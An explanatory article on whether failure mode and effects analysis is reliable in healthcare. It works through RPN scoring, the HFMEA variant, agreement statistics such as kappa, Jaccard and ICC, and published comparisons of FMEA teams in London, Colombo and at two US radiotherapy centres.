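# Is failure mode and effects analysis reliable? Agreement between assessors and reproducibility in healthcare

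## How an FMEA is done, and what it would mean for it to be reliable

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding the weak points of a process before they harm anyone. A team maps the process step by step, lists the ways each step can go wrong (its failure modes), scores each failure mode for risk, and uses the scores to decide what to fix first. Hospitals apply it to processes such as prescribing drugs, giving chemotherapy and planning radiotherapy. They allocate staff time and money according to the resulting ranked list, so it matters whether another team would have produced the same one.

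The method comes from engineering. The United States military issued a formal procedure for it in the late 1940s, and the aerospace and car industries later adopted it. Healthcare began using it in the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). The paper lists three American bodies that endorse it: the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices.

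Accreditation gave hospitals a strong reason to use FMEA. From 2001 the Joint Commission required healthcare organisations to carry out one proactive risk assessment of a high-risk procedure each year. *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the Commission did not insist on FMEA but made clear in its guidance that it expected organisations to use it. Under the looser rule in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, a hospital must select one high-risk process and assess it at least every 18 months, and must use what it learns. The rule does not specify a method. It also sets no standard of repeatability, although the same group of requirements includes one for leaders to survey their safety culture with "valid and reliable tools".

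### From process map to risk priority number

Shebl and colleagues divide an FMEA into five steps. First, the team defines the topic, usually a high-risk process. Second, it recruits members from several professions. Third, it draws the process as a flowchart and lists the possible failures with their causes and effects. Fourth, it scores the failures. Fifth, it recommends actions and ways to measure whether they worked.

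Suppose a hospital ward wants to examine how it gives insulin before meals. A doctor, a pharmacist, two nurses and a catering manager form the team. They map the process in five steps: a doctor prescribes the dose, a nurse measures the patient's blood glucose, the nurse draws up the insulin, the nurse identifies the patient and injects, and the meal arrives. The team then asks how each step could fail. A real team might find dozens of answers, but one per step is enough to show the arithmetic.

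Each failure mode then receives three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates the harm if nobody catches the failure. Occurrence (O) rates how often the failure happens. Detectability (D) runs against its name: a high D means that the failure is hard to detect before it does harm. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
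|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal arrives late, after the injection | 5 | 9 | 5 | 225 |
| Doctor prescribes the wrong dose | 7 | 6 | 4 | 168 |
| Nurse draws up ten times the dose | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Nurse enters the glucose reading in another patient's chart | 6 | 4 | 6 | 144 |
| Nurse injects the wrong patient | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |

The late meal comes out on top, even though it has the lowest severity of the five. (S, O and D are ranks, and multiplying ranks is mathematically doubtful, but most hospital teams do it.)

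Such numbers need a scale that ties them to something a person could observe. Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine wrote the scales that radiotherapy departments use, and physicists call both the group and its report TG-100. Some of its anchor points are these:

| Score | Occurrence: how often the failure happens | Severity | Detectability: share of failures that go undetected |
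|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | No effect | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.1% | Minor dosimetric error | 1% |
| 7 | Under 1% | Potentially serious toxicity, or too little dose to the tumour | 10% |
| 10 | Over 5% | Catastrophic | Over 20% |

Huq and colleagues describe the scales as closer to logarithmic than linear. On the occurrence scale, each point roughly doubles the frequency. The detectability scale is less even, and its first step, from 1 to 2, raises the undetected share from 0.01% to 0.2%, a twentyfold jump. If the insulin team borrows these frequencies, its scores for the tenfold dose become factual claims. An O of 3 means nurses make this error in about one injection in 2,000, and a D of 6 means about 5% of the errors go undetected. Few wards have such data. Huq and colleagues accept that a team must often estimate O from near misses and anecdotes, and that D will depend largely on expert opinion.

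The scores also depend on which checks the assessors assume are in place. The TG-100 group scored every failure as though there were no specific quality checks, because it wanted to design those checks from the ground up. An assessor who follows that instruction will give the tenfold dose a high D, while a colleague who assumes the ward's usual second check will give it a low one, even though neither has misjudged the ward.

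To choose where to act, TG-100 selects the steps with the highest 20–25% of RPNs and adds any step with high severity, which the group defined as 8 or more. On the insulin ward, the first rule selects the late meal. The second adds the tenfold dose and the injection into the wrong patient, which has the lowest RPN.

Other hospitals use other scales and limits. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen, 2025) reviewed 18 studies from children's hospitals. Some teams scored from 1 to 5 and others from 1 to 10. Even among teams that used the 10-point scale for all three scores, one treated an RPN above 63 as high risk and another set the limit at 150. One team worked with 20 failure modes and another with 702. These figures show how much the method leaves to the people who apply it, but they do not measure disagreement, because the processes also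 differed. The review also covers failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a form of FMEA that follows the same procedure and names the ranking step explicitly.

### The Veterans Affairs variant

The United States Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, found the industrial version awkward. When its staff applied the standard definition of severity to healthcare, they kept scoring failures 10, because a failure in patient care is likely to injure somebody. Its National Center for Patient Safety therefore built Healthcare FMEA (HFMEA). *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) describes the method. The centre trained all 163 VA medical centres to use it in a two-hour videoconference in August 2001.

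HFMEA scores only severity and probability, each in four categories. Severity runs from minor (1) through moderate and major to catastrophic (4). Probability runs from remote (1), meaning once in 5 to 30 years, through uncommon and occasional to frequent (4), meaning several times in a year. The hazard score is severity multiplied by probability, so it ranges from 1 to 16, and six of the sixteen combinations reach the cut-off of 8. A moderate event scores 8 if the team rates it frequent, but 6, below the cut-off, if the team rates it occasional.

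The team then applies a decision tree. If a failure mode scores 8 or more, the team checks whether an effective control already exists. If it scores less, the team does this only when the failure mode is a single point weakness, a step so critical that its failure alone would bring down the system or cause an adverse event. The team stops if it finds an effective control, or if the hazard is so obvious that staff would notice it in time. Otherwise it goes on to causes and remedies. In the worked example by DeRosier and colleagues, about a laboratory test for prostate disease, a technician's fatigue scored 6 but went forward because it was a single point weakness. Poor lighting scored 2, and the team took it no further.

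HFMEA keeps detectability as a yes-or-no question, and it keeps several other judgements on which assessors can disagree. In the tenfold insulin dose example, a ward that gives 20 injections a day gives 7,300 a year, so an error in one injection out of 2,000 happens three or four times a year. TG-100 gives that rate a 3 out of 10 and describes it as "relatively few failures", while HFMEA puts it in the top category, frequent. With a severity of major, the hazard score is 12, well over the cut-off. If the team then accepts the second nurse's check as an effective control, it removes the failure mode from the list.

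### Four questions about repeatability

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, define reliability as the extent to which measurements can be replicated. Several things in an FMEA could be replicated, and a study of its "reliability" may have tested only one of them.

Inter-rater agreement, in the strict sense, is the extent to which individuals agree when each scores alone. To test it, a researcher gives several people the same list of failure modes and the same scales. It is the easiest kind of reliability to test, because everything except the assessor stays fixed.

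Two teams that analyse the same process from scratch can disagree about where it starts, how finely to divide it and what can go wrong, as well as how to score it. Their RPNs can be compared only for the failure modes that both teams listed. Discussion within each team also hides disagreement among its members. A study of two teams provides only one comparison between teams, however many failure modes they list.

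Hospitals may disagree for good reasons. A failure may really be more frequent at one hospital than another because one has electronic prescribing and the other uses paper charts. Huq and colleagues expect each clinic to have its own process map and FMEA, and warn readers against adopting the published example as it stands. A difference between two sites therefore reflects both real differences in risk and differences in judgement. Only a study that gives both sites the same described process can separate the two.

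The last question is whether a team gives the same scores when it repeats the analysis later. Two main things can distort this comparison. People who remember their earlier scores will repeat them, which makes the method look more reliable than it is. Over a longer interval the process itself changes, perhaps because the hospital acted on the first analysis, and even a reliable method should then give different scores.

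None of the four is the same as validity, which Shebl and colleagues describe as whether an instrument measures what it aims to measure. Agreement is necessary for trusting the scores but not sufficient. Suppose all five members of the insulin team give the late meal an O of 9, a rate of just under 5% on the TG-100 scale, but the kitchen's records show one late meal in 1,000. The team agrees perfectly and is wrong by a factor of almost fifty. Poor reliability still limits validity, because if one assessor scores a failure 3 and another scores it 8, at least one of them is wrong.

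### Agreement on categories and lists

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two assessors give the same answer. Its weakness is that it also counts agreement that happens by chance. Suppose two assessors review the same 100 failure modes and each mark 20 for action. If they both mark 10 of the same items, they both leave 70 unmarked, so they agree on 80% of the list. But if each had marked 20 items at random, they would on average both mark 4% of the list and both leave 64% unmarked, and so agree on 68%.

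Kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two assessors score (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to these statistics, notes that many textbooks recommend 80% agreement as the minimum, which these assessors meet. But their kappa of 0.38 is only "fair" on the commonly used verbal scale, and McHugh regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate.

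Kappa also has a weakness, since it assumes that assessors guess independently and guess each category about as often as they use it in their answers. When nearly every item falls into one category, chance agreement is high and kappa can be low even though assessors seldom differ. McHugh cites a laboratory study with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.56, and advises researchers to report both figures. Her guide also treats percentage agreement as the percentage of data that are correct, but two assessors who agree can both be wrong. On a ten-point scale, plain kappa and percentage agreement count a disagreement between 7 and 8 as heavily as one between 1 and 10. A weighted kappa penalises large gaps more than small ones.

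Kappa cannot compare two teams' lists of failure modes, because nobody can count the failures that both teams overlooked. The Jaccard index doesn't need that count. It divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If one team lists 40 failure modes and another lists 30, with 20 in common, the two lists hold 50 different items and the index is 20/50, or 0.40. A study could also report this overlap as "two-thirds of the second team's failures also appeared on the first team's list", which sounds better, so it matters which figure a study reports. In the earlier example, the two assessors' lists of items for action have 10 of 30 different items in common, a Jaccard index of 0.33.

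### Agreement on scores

FMEA exists to rank failures, so a natural test of its reliability is whether two teams' rankings match. Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one. If a second team ranks the five insulin failures in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 against the first team's 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the correlation is a high 0.80, yet the teams disagree about what to fix first. A swap at the top of the list lowers the correlation as much as a swap at the bottom, but a hospital that can afford only one repair needs to know only which failure ranks first.

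Two assessors can also have a perfect rank correlation yet disagree on every score. The insulin team gave its five failures severities of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If a more lenient assessor gave them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the order would be the same and the rank correlation would be 1, but percentage agreement would be zero. If the hospital then applied an RPN threshold of 150, with the O and D scores unchanged, three failure modes would exceed it using the team's severities and none would using the lenient assessor's.

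The intraclass correlation (ICC) can register this kind of gap. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

The ICC comes in several forms, which differ mainly in what they count as error. The consistency form ignores a constant difference between assessors, while the absolute agreement form counts it as error. For the severity scores above, the consistency ICC is 1. The variance between failure modes is 2.5 and the variance due to the assessors' different levels is 2, so the absolute agreement ICC is 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, take a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC as evidence of systematic bias. Consistency may be enough for an FMEA that only ranks failure modes, but an FMEA with a fixed cut-off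 needs absolute agreement.

Koo and Li suggest treating ICC values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent. They apply these bands to the confidence interval and not just to the single estimate, and they recommend at least 30 varied items and three assessors. The items need to vary because the ICC depends on how widely the true severities are spread. Assessors with an error variance of 0.5 will reach an ICC of 0.89 if the true severities have a variance of 4, but only 0.33 if they have a variance of 0.25. The VA staff who kept scoring severity at 10 would have shown excellent percentage agreement and an ICC close to zero. Both figures would have been correct, since the staff agreed with each other but the scale was not separating one failure from another.

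A second choice concerns whose reliability the ICC describes: that of one assessor, or that of the average of several. Averaging dilutes individual error. As ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, set out, the ICC for a mean of k assessors has the same form as the ICC for one, with the error variance divided by k. If r is the reliability of a single assessor, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the mean:

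R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If assessors have a single-rater ICC of 0.30, which is poor, the mean of five assessors' scores has a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or 0.68, and the mean of ten reaches 0.81. It takes seven such assessors to reach 0.75 and twenty-one to reach 0.90. DeRosier and colleagues recommend HFMEA teams of six to ten people, so a team of the usual size could produce respectable averages even if its members agree poorly. A study can also correctly report an ICC of either 0.30 or 0.81 for the same ten people's scores. The lower figure applies when one safety officer fills in the form alone, and the higher one when a hospital averages ten independent forms. Readers need to know which of the two a study reports to interpret its ICC.

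The formula holds only if the assessors score independently, and averaging does not remove an error that they all share. Many hospital teams use consensus scoring instead of averaging, which means they discuss each failure mode and record one agreed number. That number is a single rating regardless of the team's size, so measuring its reliability requires a second team.

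## What happens when two teams analyse the same process

To test an FMEA as a whole, a researcher must have two teams carry out every stage separately and then compare their results. Shebl (2010) did this in London for a doctoral thesis, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, which includes both teams' full worksheets.

### Two hospital teams in London

Shebl recruited fourteen staff from two teaching hospitals in one NHS trust and split them into two teams of seven according to when they could attend. Both teams analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin in adult inpatients. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high, so staff have to measure blood levels and adjust the treatment. The two hospitals used the same antibiotic guidelines. Shebl and her supervisor, Nick Barber, facilitated both teams and gave them the same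 first and last step of the process, the same ground rules and the same 10-point scales. Each team met four times for 90 minutes and agreed its scores by discussion.

The teams differed in their mix of roles. Each included a senior doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse, but team 1 also had a second doctor, a laboratory manager and a risk manager, while four of team 2's seven members were pharmacists.

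| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps | 8 | 10 | | |
| Sub-processes | 23 | 29 | | |
| Failure modes | 50 | 50 | 17 | 0.20 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 | 0.16 |
| Total RPN, shared failure modes | 1,165 | 4,518 | | |
| Total RPN, all failure modes | 3,589 | 11,585 | | |

The teams agreed most closely on the process maps. Both maps covered prescribing, giving and monitoring the drugs, and the differences seem to reflect who was on each team. Only the team with the laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a main step, and the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

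The lists of failure modes overlapped much less. Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, dividing the 17 shared failures by the 100 entries on the two lists. Two identical lists would score only 50% on that measure. The Jaccard index, which counts each shared failure once, is 17 / (50 + 50 − 17), or 0.20.

The figure of 17 depends on what counts as the same failure. Some matches are generous, such as the one that pairs not checking the results of a bacterial culture with not sending a sample for culture. Other close matches are missing from the 17. Both worksheets include not following a treatment protocol, not following the correct protocol, and prescribing without taking kidney function into account. The teams had put these three failures under different steps of their maps, which may be why they were left out of a comparison organised by step. Adding them would raise the index to 20/80, or 0.25,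 which is still low.

No shared failure received the same RPN from both teams. Team 2 gave the higher number to 16 of the 17. Its RPN was at least double team 1's for 14 of them and at least ten times as high for five. Overall, it scored the shared failures almost four times as high. (Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, presents 1,165 and 4,518 as the totals for the whole analysis, but they cover only the shared failures. The ratio for the full lists is about 3.2.)

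The worksheets show where such gaps came from. Both teams listed the drug being out of stock, and they nearly agreed on how often this happens, with occurrence scores of 8 and 7. Team 1 expected a minor delay and gave a severity of 2, a minor annoyance on the scale, while team 2 gave a 6, a minor injury. Team 1 also thought staff were almost certain to notice the problem and gave a detectability score of 1, while team 2 gave a 5. The resulting RPNs were 16 and 210. For prescribing the wrong dose, the teams differed only on detectability, 2 against 4, which doubled the RPN from 80 to 160. Detectability also seems to account for much of the overall gap. When Shebl left it out, the totals for all 50 failures fell to 1,238 and 2,056, so team 2's total was only 1.7 times as high.

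Shebl compared the teams' scores for the shared failures with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. The teams differed significantly on severity, detectability and RPN, but not on occurrence (p = 0.069). This is weak evidence that they agreed on occurrence, because the sample is small and the test doesn't account for which score belongs to which failure. If two teams gave the same set of numbers to different failures, the test would find no difference between them.

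The two teams also ranked the 17 shared failures differently, so their disagreement was not only a matter of Team 2 scoring more harshly. The Spearman correlation between their RPNs is about 0.40, but with so few failures the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.7.

The teams had no failures in common at the top of their lists. Team 1's five highest RPNs were for unclear changes on the prescription, failure to monitor changes in treatment, doctors not seeing test results, and two failures to take account of the patient's kidneys. Team 2's three highest were for giving the drug at the wrong time, giving it at the wrong rate, and giving it late because staff were waiting for a blood result. Inaccurate and slow laboratory results came next. Team 1 ranked the wrong time and the wrong rate joint twelfth. It ranked prescribing without regard to kidney function joint fourth,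 while team 2 ranked its own version of that failure joint last, with an RPN of 32.

Some of this comparison is less precise than a ranking of 50 items suggests, because team 2 usually gave the same set of scores to all the failures in a sub-process. Its top three failures share an RPN of 576, and three more tied at 360 for the two remaining places in the top five. The practical difference between the teams is still large. A hospital that acted on every RPN of 168 or more would have addressed three failures from team 1's list and 34 from team 2's.

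Most of the causes and recommendations that both teams named would apply to any ward. The shared causes included lack of knowledge, lack of time and poor communication, and the shared recommendations included staff training, electronic prescribing and more doctors. For the top five failures, the teams shared only one recommendation, which was to educate staff. Team 1 also recommended a special section of the drug chart for these two antibiotics, while team 2 recommended that whoever takes the blood sample should record the time.

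Shebl attributes the differences partly to who was on each team. She found team 1 relaxed and quick to agree. In team 2, the four pharmacists dominated the discussion, and an outspoken consultant saw things somewhat differently from the rest. With only two teams, nobody can separate the effects of profession and personality.

### Two teams of pharmacists in Colombo

A study from Sri Lanka found much more overlap, although it was meant to make a pharmacy safer, not to test the method. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) describe an FMEA of how a teaching hospital in Colombo dispenses medicines to outpatients. The department had 15 pharmacists for about 4,500 patients a day. Thirteen of them took part, in two teams so that the counters could stay open. The same researcher facilitated both teams, and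 each team met five times, for two hours each time. They rated severity and occurrence from 1 to 5 and detectability from 1 to 4. These scales were shorter than the London ones, and the highest possible RPN was 100.

Team A mapped eight main steps and listed 48 failure modes, while team B mapped five and listed 42. Anjalee and colleagues report that 69 of the 90 were common to both teams, and they take this as a sign that the method is reliable.

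However, the 90 are entries on two lists, not 90 different failures. The results table merges similar entries into 42 rows, of which 24 come from both teams, ten from team A only and eight from team B only. If 69 entries were shared, as reported, then 21 were not, yet only 18 rows belong to a single team. The merging may explain this difference, since one row can stand for several entries. The Jaccard index from the table is 24/42, or 0.57. Treating the 69 entries as 34 or 35 matching pairs gives an index slightly above 0.6.

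Either way, the overlap in Colombo was about three times that in London. The published percentages, 77% in Colombo and 17% in London, exaggerate the difference because the two studies counted overlap differently. London's overlap would be 37% by the Colombo method, since 37 of its 100 entries had a match on the other team's list.

Two teams can also produce lists of similar length but find their failures in different parts of the process. Team A found 14 failures in handing over medicines with spoken instructions, and team B found six. In selecting and labelling pre-packed medicines, team A found five and team B found 12.

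The two teams' RPNs are equal in four of the 24 shared rows and differ by less than a factor of two in nine. In the other 11, one team's RPN is at least twice the other's. The largest gap is sixfold and occurs in three rows. One of these is copying the wrong dose or frequency onto the label, which team A scored 36, its second-highest RPN, and team B scored 6. On these short scales, a twofold gap can reflect a small disagreement, because raising one score from 1 to 2 doubles the RPN. The teams' overall scoring levels were also closer than in London, with RPNs for the shared failures adding up to 412 for team A and 275 for team B.

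The two teams largely agreed on what could go wrong but showed almost no agreement on which of the shared failures mattered most. The Spearman correlation between their RPNs for the 24 shared failures is about 0.04. Only one failure, incomplete handwritten labels, was among both team A's four highest RPNs and team B's three highest.

Both teams proposed more training, colour-coded labels and a uniform arrangement of the shelves. But team A proposed hiring more pharmacists to address 28 of its 48 failures, while team B did so for only four. Team B mainly proposed having a second pharmacist check medicines before they went out.

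The Colombo lists overlapped much more than the London ones, partly because the Colombo process was narrower. It began when a patient handed over a prescription at a counter and ended at the same counter, whereas the London process ran from a doctor's decision to start treatment, through wards and laboratories, to the decision to stop. The Colombo team members also all belonged to one profession and one department, and did the work they were analysing every day. Anjalee and colleagues had balanced the teams by seniority, and all the members had attended the same medication safety workshop five months earlier.

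The shared facilitator explains less, because the London teams also shared facilitators. In both studies, a facilitator who had heard one team's ideas could have unintentionally steered the other towards them. Colleagues in a department of 15 could also have discussed the exercise between meetings, which may account for some of the overlap. The Colombo study describes no precaution against such discussion.

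High overlap is not always a good sign, since two teams of pharmacists may agree partly because they overlook the same failures. Mixed teams add the knowledge of nurses, doctors and laboratory staff, but their lists will probably diverge more if they draw on different people. Twelve of the 13 members of the Colombo teams said that the failures and scores depended on the experience of the individuals involved.

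### Failures that a team never lists

Omitting a failure damages an FMEA more than scoring it too low, because no rule can select a failure that isn't on the worksheet. An underrated failure is still listed, so someone can question its score or another rule can select it, as the TG-100 severity rule did for the injection into the wrong patient on the insulin ward.

This would matter less if teams overlooked only trivial failures. The Colombo study allows a partial check, because each team also scored the failures that only the other team had found.

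| Failure mode | Listed by | RPN from the team that listed it | RPN from the team that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist guesses at an unclear prescription | Team A | 8 | 18 |
| Pharmacist fails to hand over a filled packet | Team A | 12 | 18 |
| Support staff seal the wrong medicine in a packet | Team B | 12 | 12 |
| Pharmacist does not check the quality of an envelope | Team A | 15 | 2 |
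| Pharmacist marks an available medicine as out of stock | Team B | 12 | 1 |

In 13 of the 18 cases, the team that had missed the failure gave it a lower RPN than the team that had listed it, so teams may well tend to overlook failures they consider minor. But in the other five cases the score was equal or higher. Team B scored guessing at an unclear prescription only because team A had listed it, yet gave it an RPN of 18, higher than it gave 20 of the 24 failures that both teams had listed.

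In London, Shebl sent the finished worksheets to senior doctors outside the teams, and three replied. One of them, reviewing team 1's work, pointed out that a drug level means little unless staff record when they gave the dose and when they took the blood. The doctor called failure to do this "THE commonest failing" and noted that team 1 had not listed it. Team 2 had listed it as a cause of inaccurate results, which it put in its top five. This suggests that team 1's omission was not minor, although one doctor's opinion cannot establish how common the problem is. Shebl and colleagues later reported that neither team had listed omitted doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often.

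The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. In London, 17 of team 2's 50 failures, about a third, were on team 1's list. If team 1 found about a third of all failures, the total would be 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147, while the two teams together listed 83. The same calculation for the Colombo table gives 34 × 32 / 24, or about 45, compared with 42 listed.

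These totals are very rough because a team can divide one failure into as many parts as it likes. The calculation also assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. Colleagues with similar training tend to think of the same obvious failures, which makes the estimates too low.

### How much two pairs of teams can show

Few other studies make this kind of comparison, and none repeats the London design. The closest, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), examined a community service for patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups of five took part, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group used HFMEA and the other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a quicker form of brainstorming in which facilitators ask what would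 happen if each step went wrong. The HFMEA group listed 72 risks in a six-hour session, and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two hours. Each group found fewer than half of the risks on the other's list.

Potts and colleagues gave both groups the same facilitators and the same ready-made process map, so differences in mapping cannot explain the gap. Differences in method and in time could, so the study does not isolate the effect of changing the team. It also shows that comparing two lists is hard. When two of the researchers independently judged which risks matched, their first attempt had a kappa of only 0.48. They reached agreement only after adding a category for partial matches and discussing the remaining disagreements. The counts of shared failures in London (17) and Colombo (24) are uncertain for the same reason.

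Studies that put teams in different hospitals are harder still to interpret. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* describes analyses of two intensive care units in different hospitals. One team listed 378 failure modes and judged 18 of them unacceptable, while the other listed 184 and judged 42 unacceptable. The units themselves differed, which may explain why the longer list had fewer unacceptable failures. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, teams in Singapore and London analysed the move to dialysis at home separately and then adjusted the results together. This is a sensible way to get a fuller list, but the joint version no longer shows how far the teams had disagreed.

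The London and Colombo studies are therefore the only direct comparisons here, and each compared just two teams. The London study shows that teams following the same instructions can reach different results, but not whether a fourfold gap in scores is typical. The two studies differ in too many ways for their results to be averaged.

Two teams give a very imprecise estimate of how much results vary between teams. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from a little under half the observed value to about 32 times it. With ten teams, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Each London team used 42 hours of clinicians' time in meetings, so a ten-team version of the study would need 420 hours.

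## How scores differ between professions, between hospitals and over time

Assessors who work from the same list of failure modes can disagree only about the scores. Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, compared scores for a shared list at two American cancer centres, the Karmanos Cancer Institute in Detroit and the Dana-Farber/Brigham and Women's Cancer Center in Boston. Both use total body irradiation to treat leukaemia and other cancers that affect the whole body. They have the same model of cobalt-60 machine, and their procedures differ only in fairly minor ways.

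### One list and thirteen assessors

Staff from both hospitals drew the process map and listed the failure modes together, then asked the machine's manufacturer to look for gaps. The final list had 87 failure modes, 57 of them in the treatment itself. Thirteen people scored the list separately on the TG-100 scales. Five were medical physicists, who usually lead quality assurance; four were radiation oncologists; and four were radiation therapists, who position the patient and run the machine. Ahmed and colleagues averaged the O, S and D scores within each group, multiplied the averages to get an RPN, and compared the groups in 13 pairs.

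| Groups compared | Failures in both top 20s | Jaccard index | Average gap in RPN, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit and Boston, all staff | 6 | 18% | 14.6 |
| Physicists and oncologists, both hospitals | 10 | 33% | 36.3 |
| Oncologists and therapists, both hospitals | 10 | 33% | 12.5 |
| Physicists and therapists, both hospitals | 9 | 29% | 41.2 |
| Detroit physicists and Boston physicists | 9 | 29% | 58.3 |
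| Detroit oncologists and Boston oncologists | 7 | 21% | 16.4 |
| Detroit therapists and Boston therapists | 6 | 18% | 18.0 |
| Detroit: physicists and oncologists | 13 | 48% | 62.9 |
| Detroit: oncologists and therapists | 10 | 33% | 22.2 |
| Detroit: physicists and therapists | 10 | 33% | 74.5 |
| Boston: physicists and oncologists | 7 | 21% | 26.1 |
| Boston: oncologists and therapists | 9 | 29% | 13.6 |
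| Boston: physicists and therapists | 6 | 18% | 26.1 |

Each hospital took the failures with its 20 highest RPNs as the first to act on. Ahmed and colleagues report that the two hospitals had six of these in common, but the published lists share seven, including a calculation error, a timer malfunction and a patient moving after being positioned. Counting seven would raise the Jaccard index to 21%. Both counts are close to chance, since two random selections of 20 from the 87 failures would share between four and five on average.

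The pattern is different for RPN, where the largest gaps involve the Detroit physicists. Their average RPN was 81.6, compared with 9.6 for the Detroit therapists. The therapists' highest RPN was 50, so any cut-off above that would have left them with nothing to fix.

Groups with very different RPNs sometimes ranked many of the same failures highest. The Detroit physicists gave higher RPNs than the oncologists, with an average difference of 62.9, but the two groups shared 13 of their top 20 failures, more than any other pair. The Boston physicists and therapists were much closer in their RPNs but shared only six.

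The study also gives no general rule about which professions agree. Physicists and oncologists agreed most closely in Detroit, but in Boston they shared fewer top failures than oncologists and therapists did.

### The wrong treatment time

The largest disagreement in the study concerned a simple error. Staff type the treatment time into the machine's console by hand, and a wrong time gives the patient the wrong dose. The Detroit therapists and physicists scored this failure as follows:

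| | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1 | 12.75 |
| Physicists | 7 | 10 | 6 | 420 |

The two groups gave the error similarly high severity scores. They disagreed about how often it happens and whether anyone would notice it, and the physicists' RPN was 33 times as high as the other group's. Much smaller differences can change what a hospital does. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that dividing the highest RPN in the combined analysis by five would move that failure from first place to 73rd.

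Either group's scores could be more accurate, since the physicists oversee safety in the department and the therapists enter the time. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may reflect a false sense of security, but they had no records to test this.

The apparent difference between the two professions could also be one physicist's habit of scoring high. Detroit had three physicists, two oncologists and two therapists, and its average occurrence score for this failure was 3.0. If three physicists had averaged 7 and two therapists 1.5, the hospital's average would have been at least 3.7, even with the lowest possible scores from the oncologists. The published averages and standard deviations fit if the physicists contributed only one set of scores, either because only one of them rated this failure or because they agreed on a joint answer. The highest RPN that any individual gave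 in the study was also exactly 420.

### Why assessors score the same failure differently

Two assessors can give the same failure mode different scores. For example, their hospitals may work differently, they may know different things about the safeguards, they may disagree about which existing checks to count, or they may interpret the scale or the failure itself differently. Group averages can also change when some people leave an item blank.

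Of the five sources of variation in scores, a perfect method would preserve only differences in how hospitals work. The failure with the highest occurrence score in Boston, a therapist getting hurt while moving a patient, ranked 66th in Detroit. Boston's therapists may really get hurt more often, or a few of them may remember one injury.

Differences in workflow do not always change scores in the expected direction. When staff measure the dose on a patient's body during treatment, they use part of the planned time and must then subtract that part from the remainder. Detroit takes these measurements on every patient, while Boston did so only when its programme was new. Yet Boston ranked forgetting the subtraction second, while Detroit did not rank it in its top 20. Detroit's staff may have become good at the subtraction or stopped worrying about it.

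A scale can tie scores more closely to the way a hospital works. In *Standardization of radiation therapy quality control system through mutual quality control*, Tanimoto, Oita and colleagues (2024) had 13 people from 12 Japanese hospitals score 60 failures in the quality control of radiotherapy machines. The study defined detectability by who does the checking. A hospital scored 1 if a qualified person did the analysis and another qualified person checked it independently, and 9 if one unqualified person worked alone. Hospitals with at least two qualified staff per machine had significantly lower RPNs than hospitals with one or none. This reflects a real difference between the hospitals, but it follows partly from how the scale defines detectability, so it does not show that better-staffed hospitals miss fewer errors.

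Knowledge of the safeguards matters most for detectability, because an assessor has to judge what colleagues in other jobs would notice. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, measured the effect at the National Cancer Centre Singapore. The treatment there tracks a metal marker inside the patient and fires the proton beam only when the marker is in the right place. Three physicists scored the failures, and three therapists scored the two parts of the process that concern them most. For the assessment of whether a patient is suitable, the physicists' ICC on detectability was 0.95. It fell to 0.39 when Koh and colleagues added the therapists. For the treatment itself it fell from 0.89 to 0.30. (Koh and colleagues do not specify which form of the ICC they used, so the falls are more informative than the exact values.)

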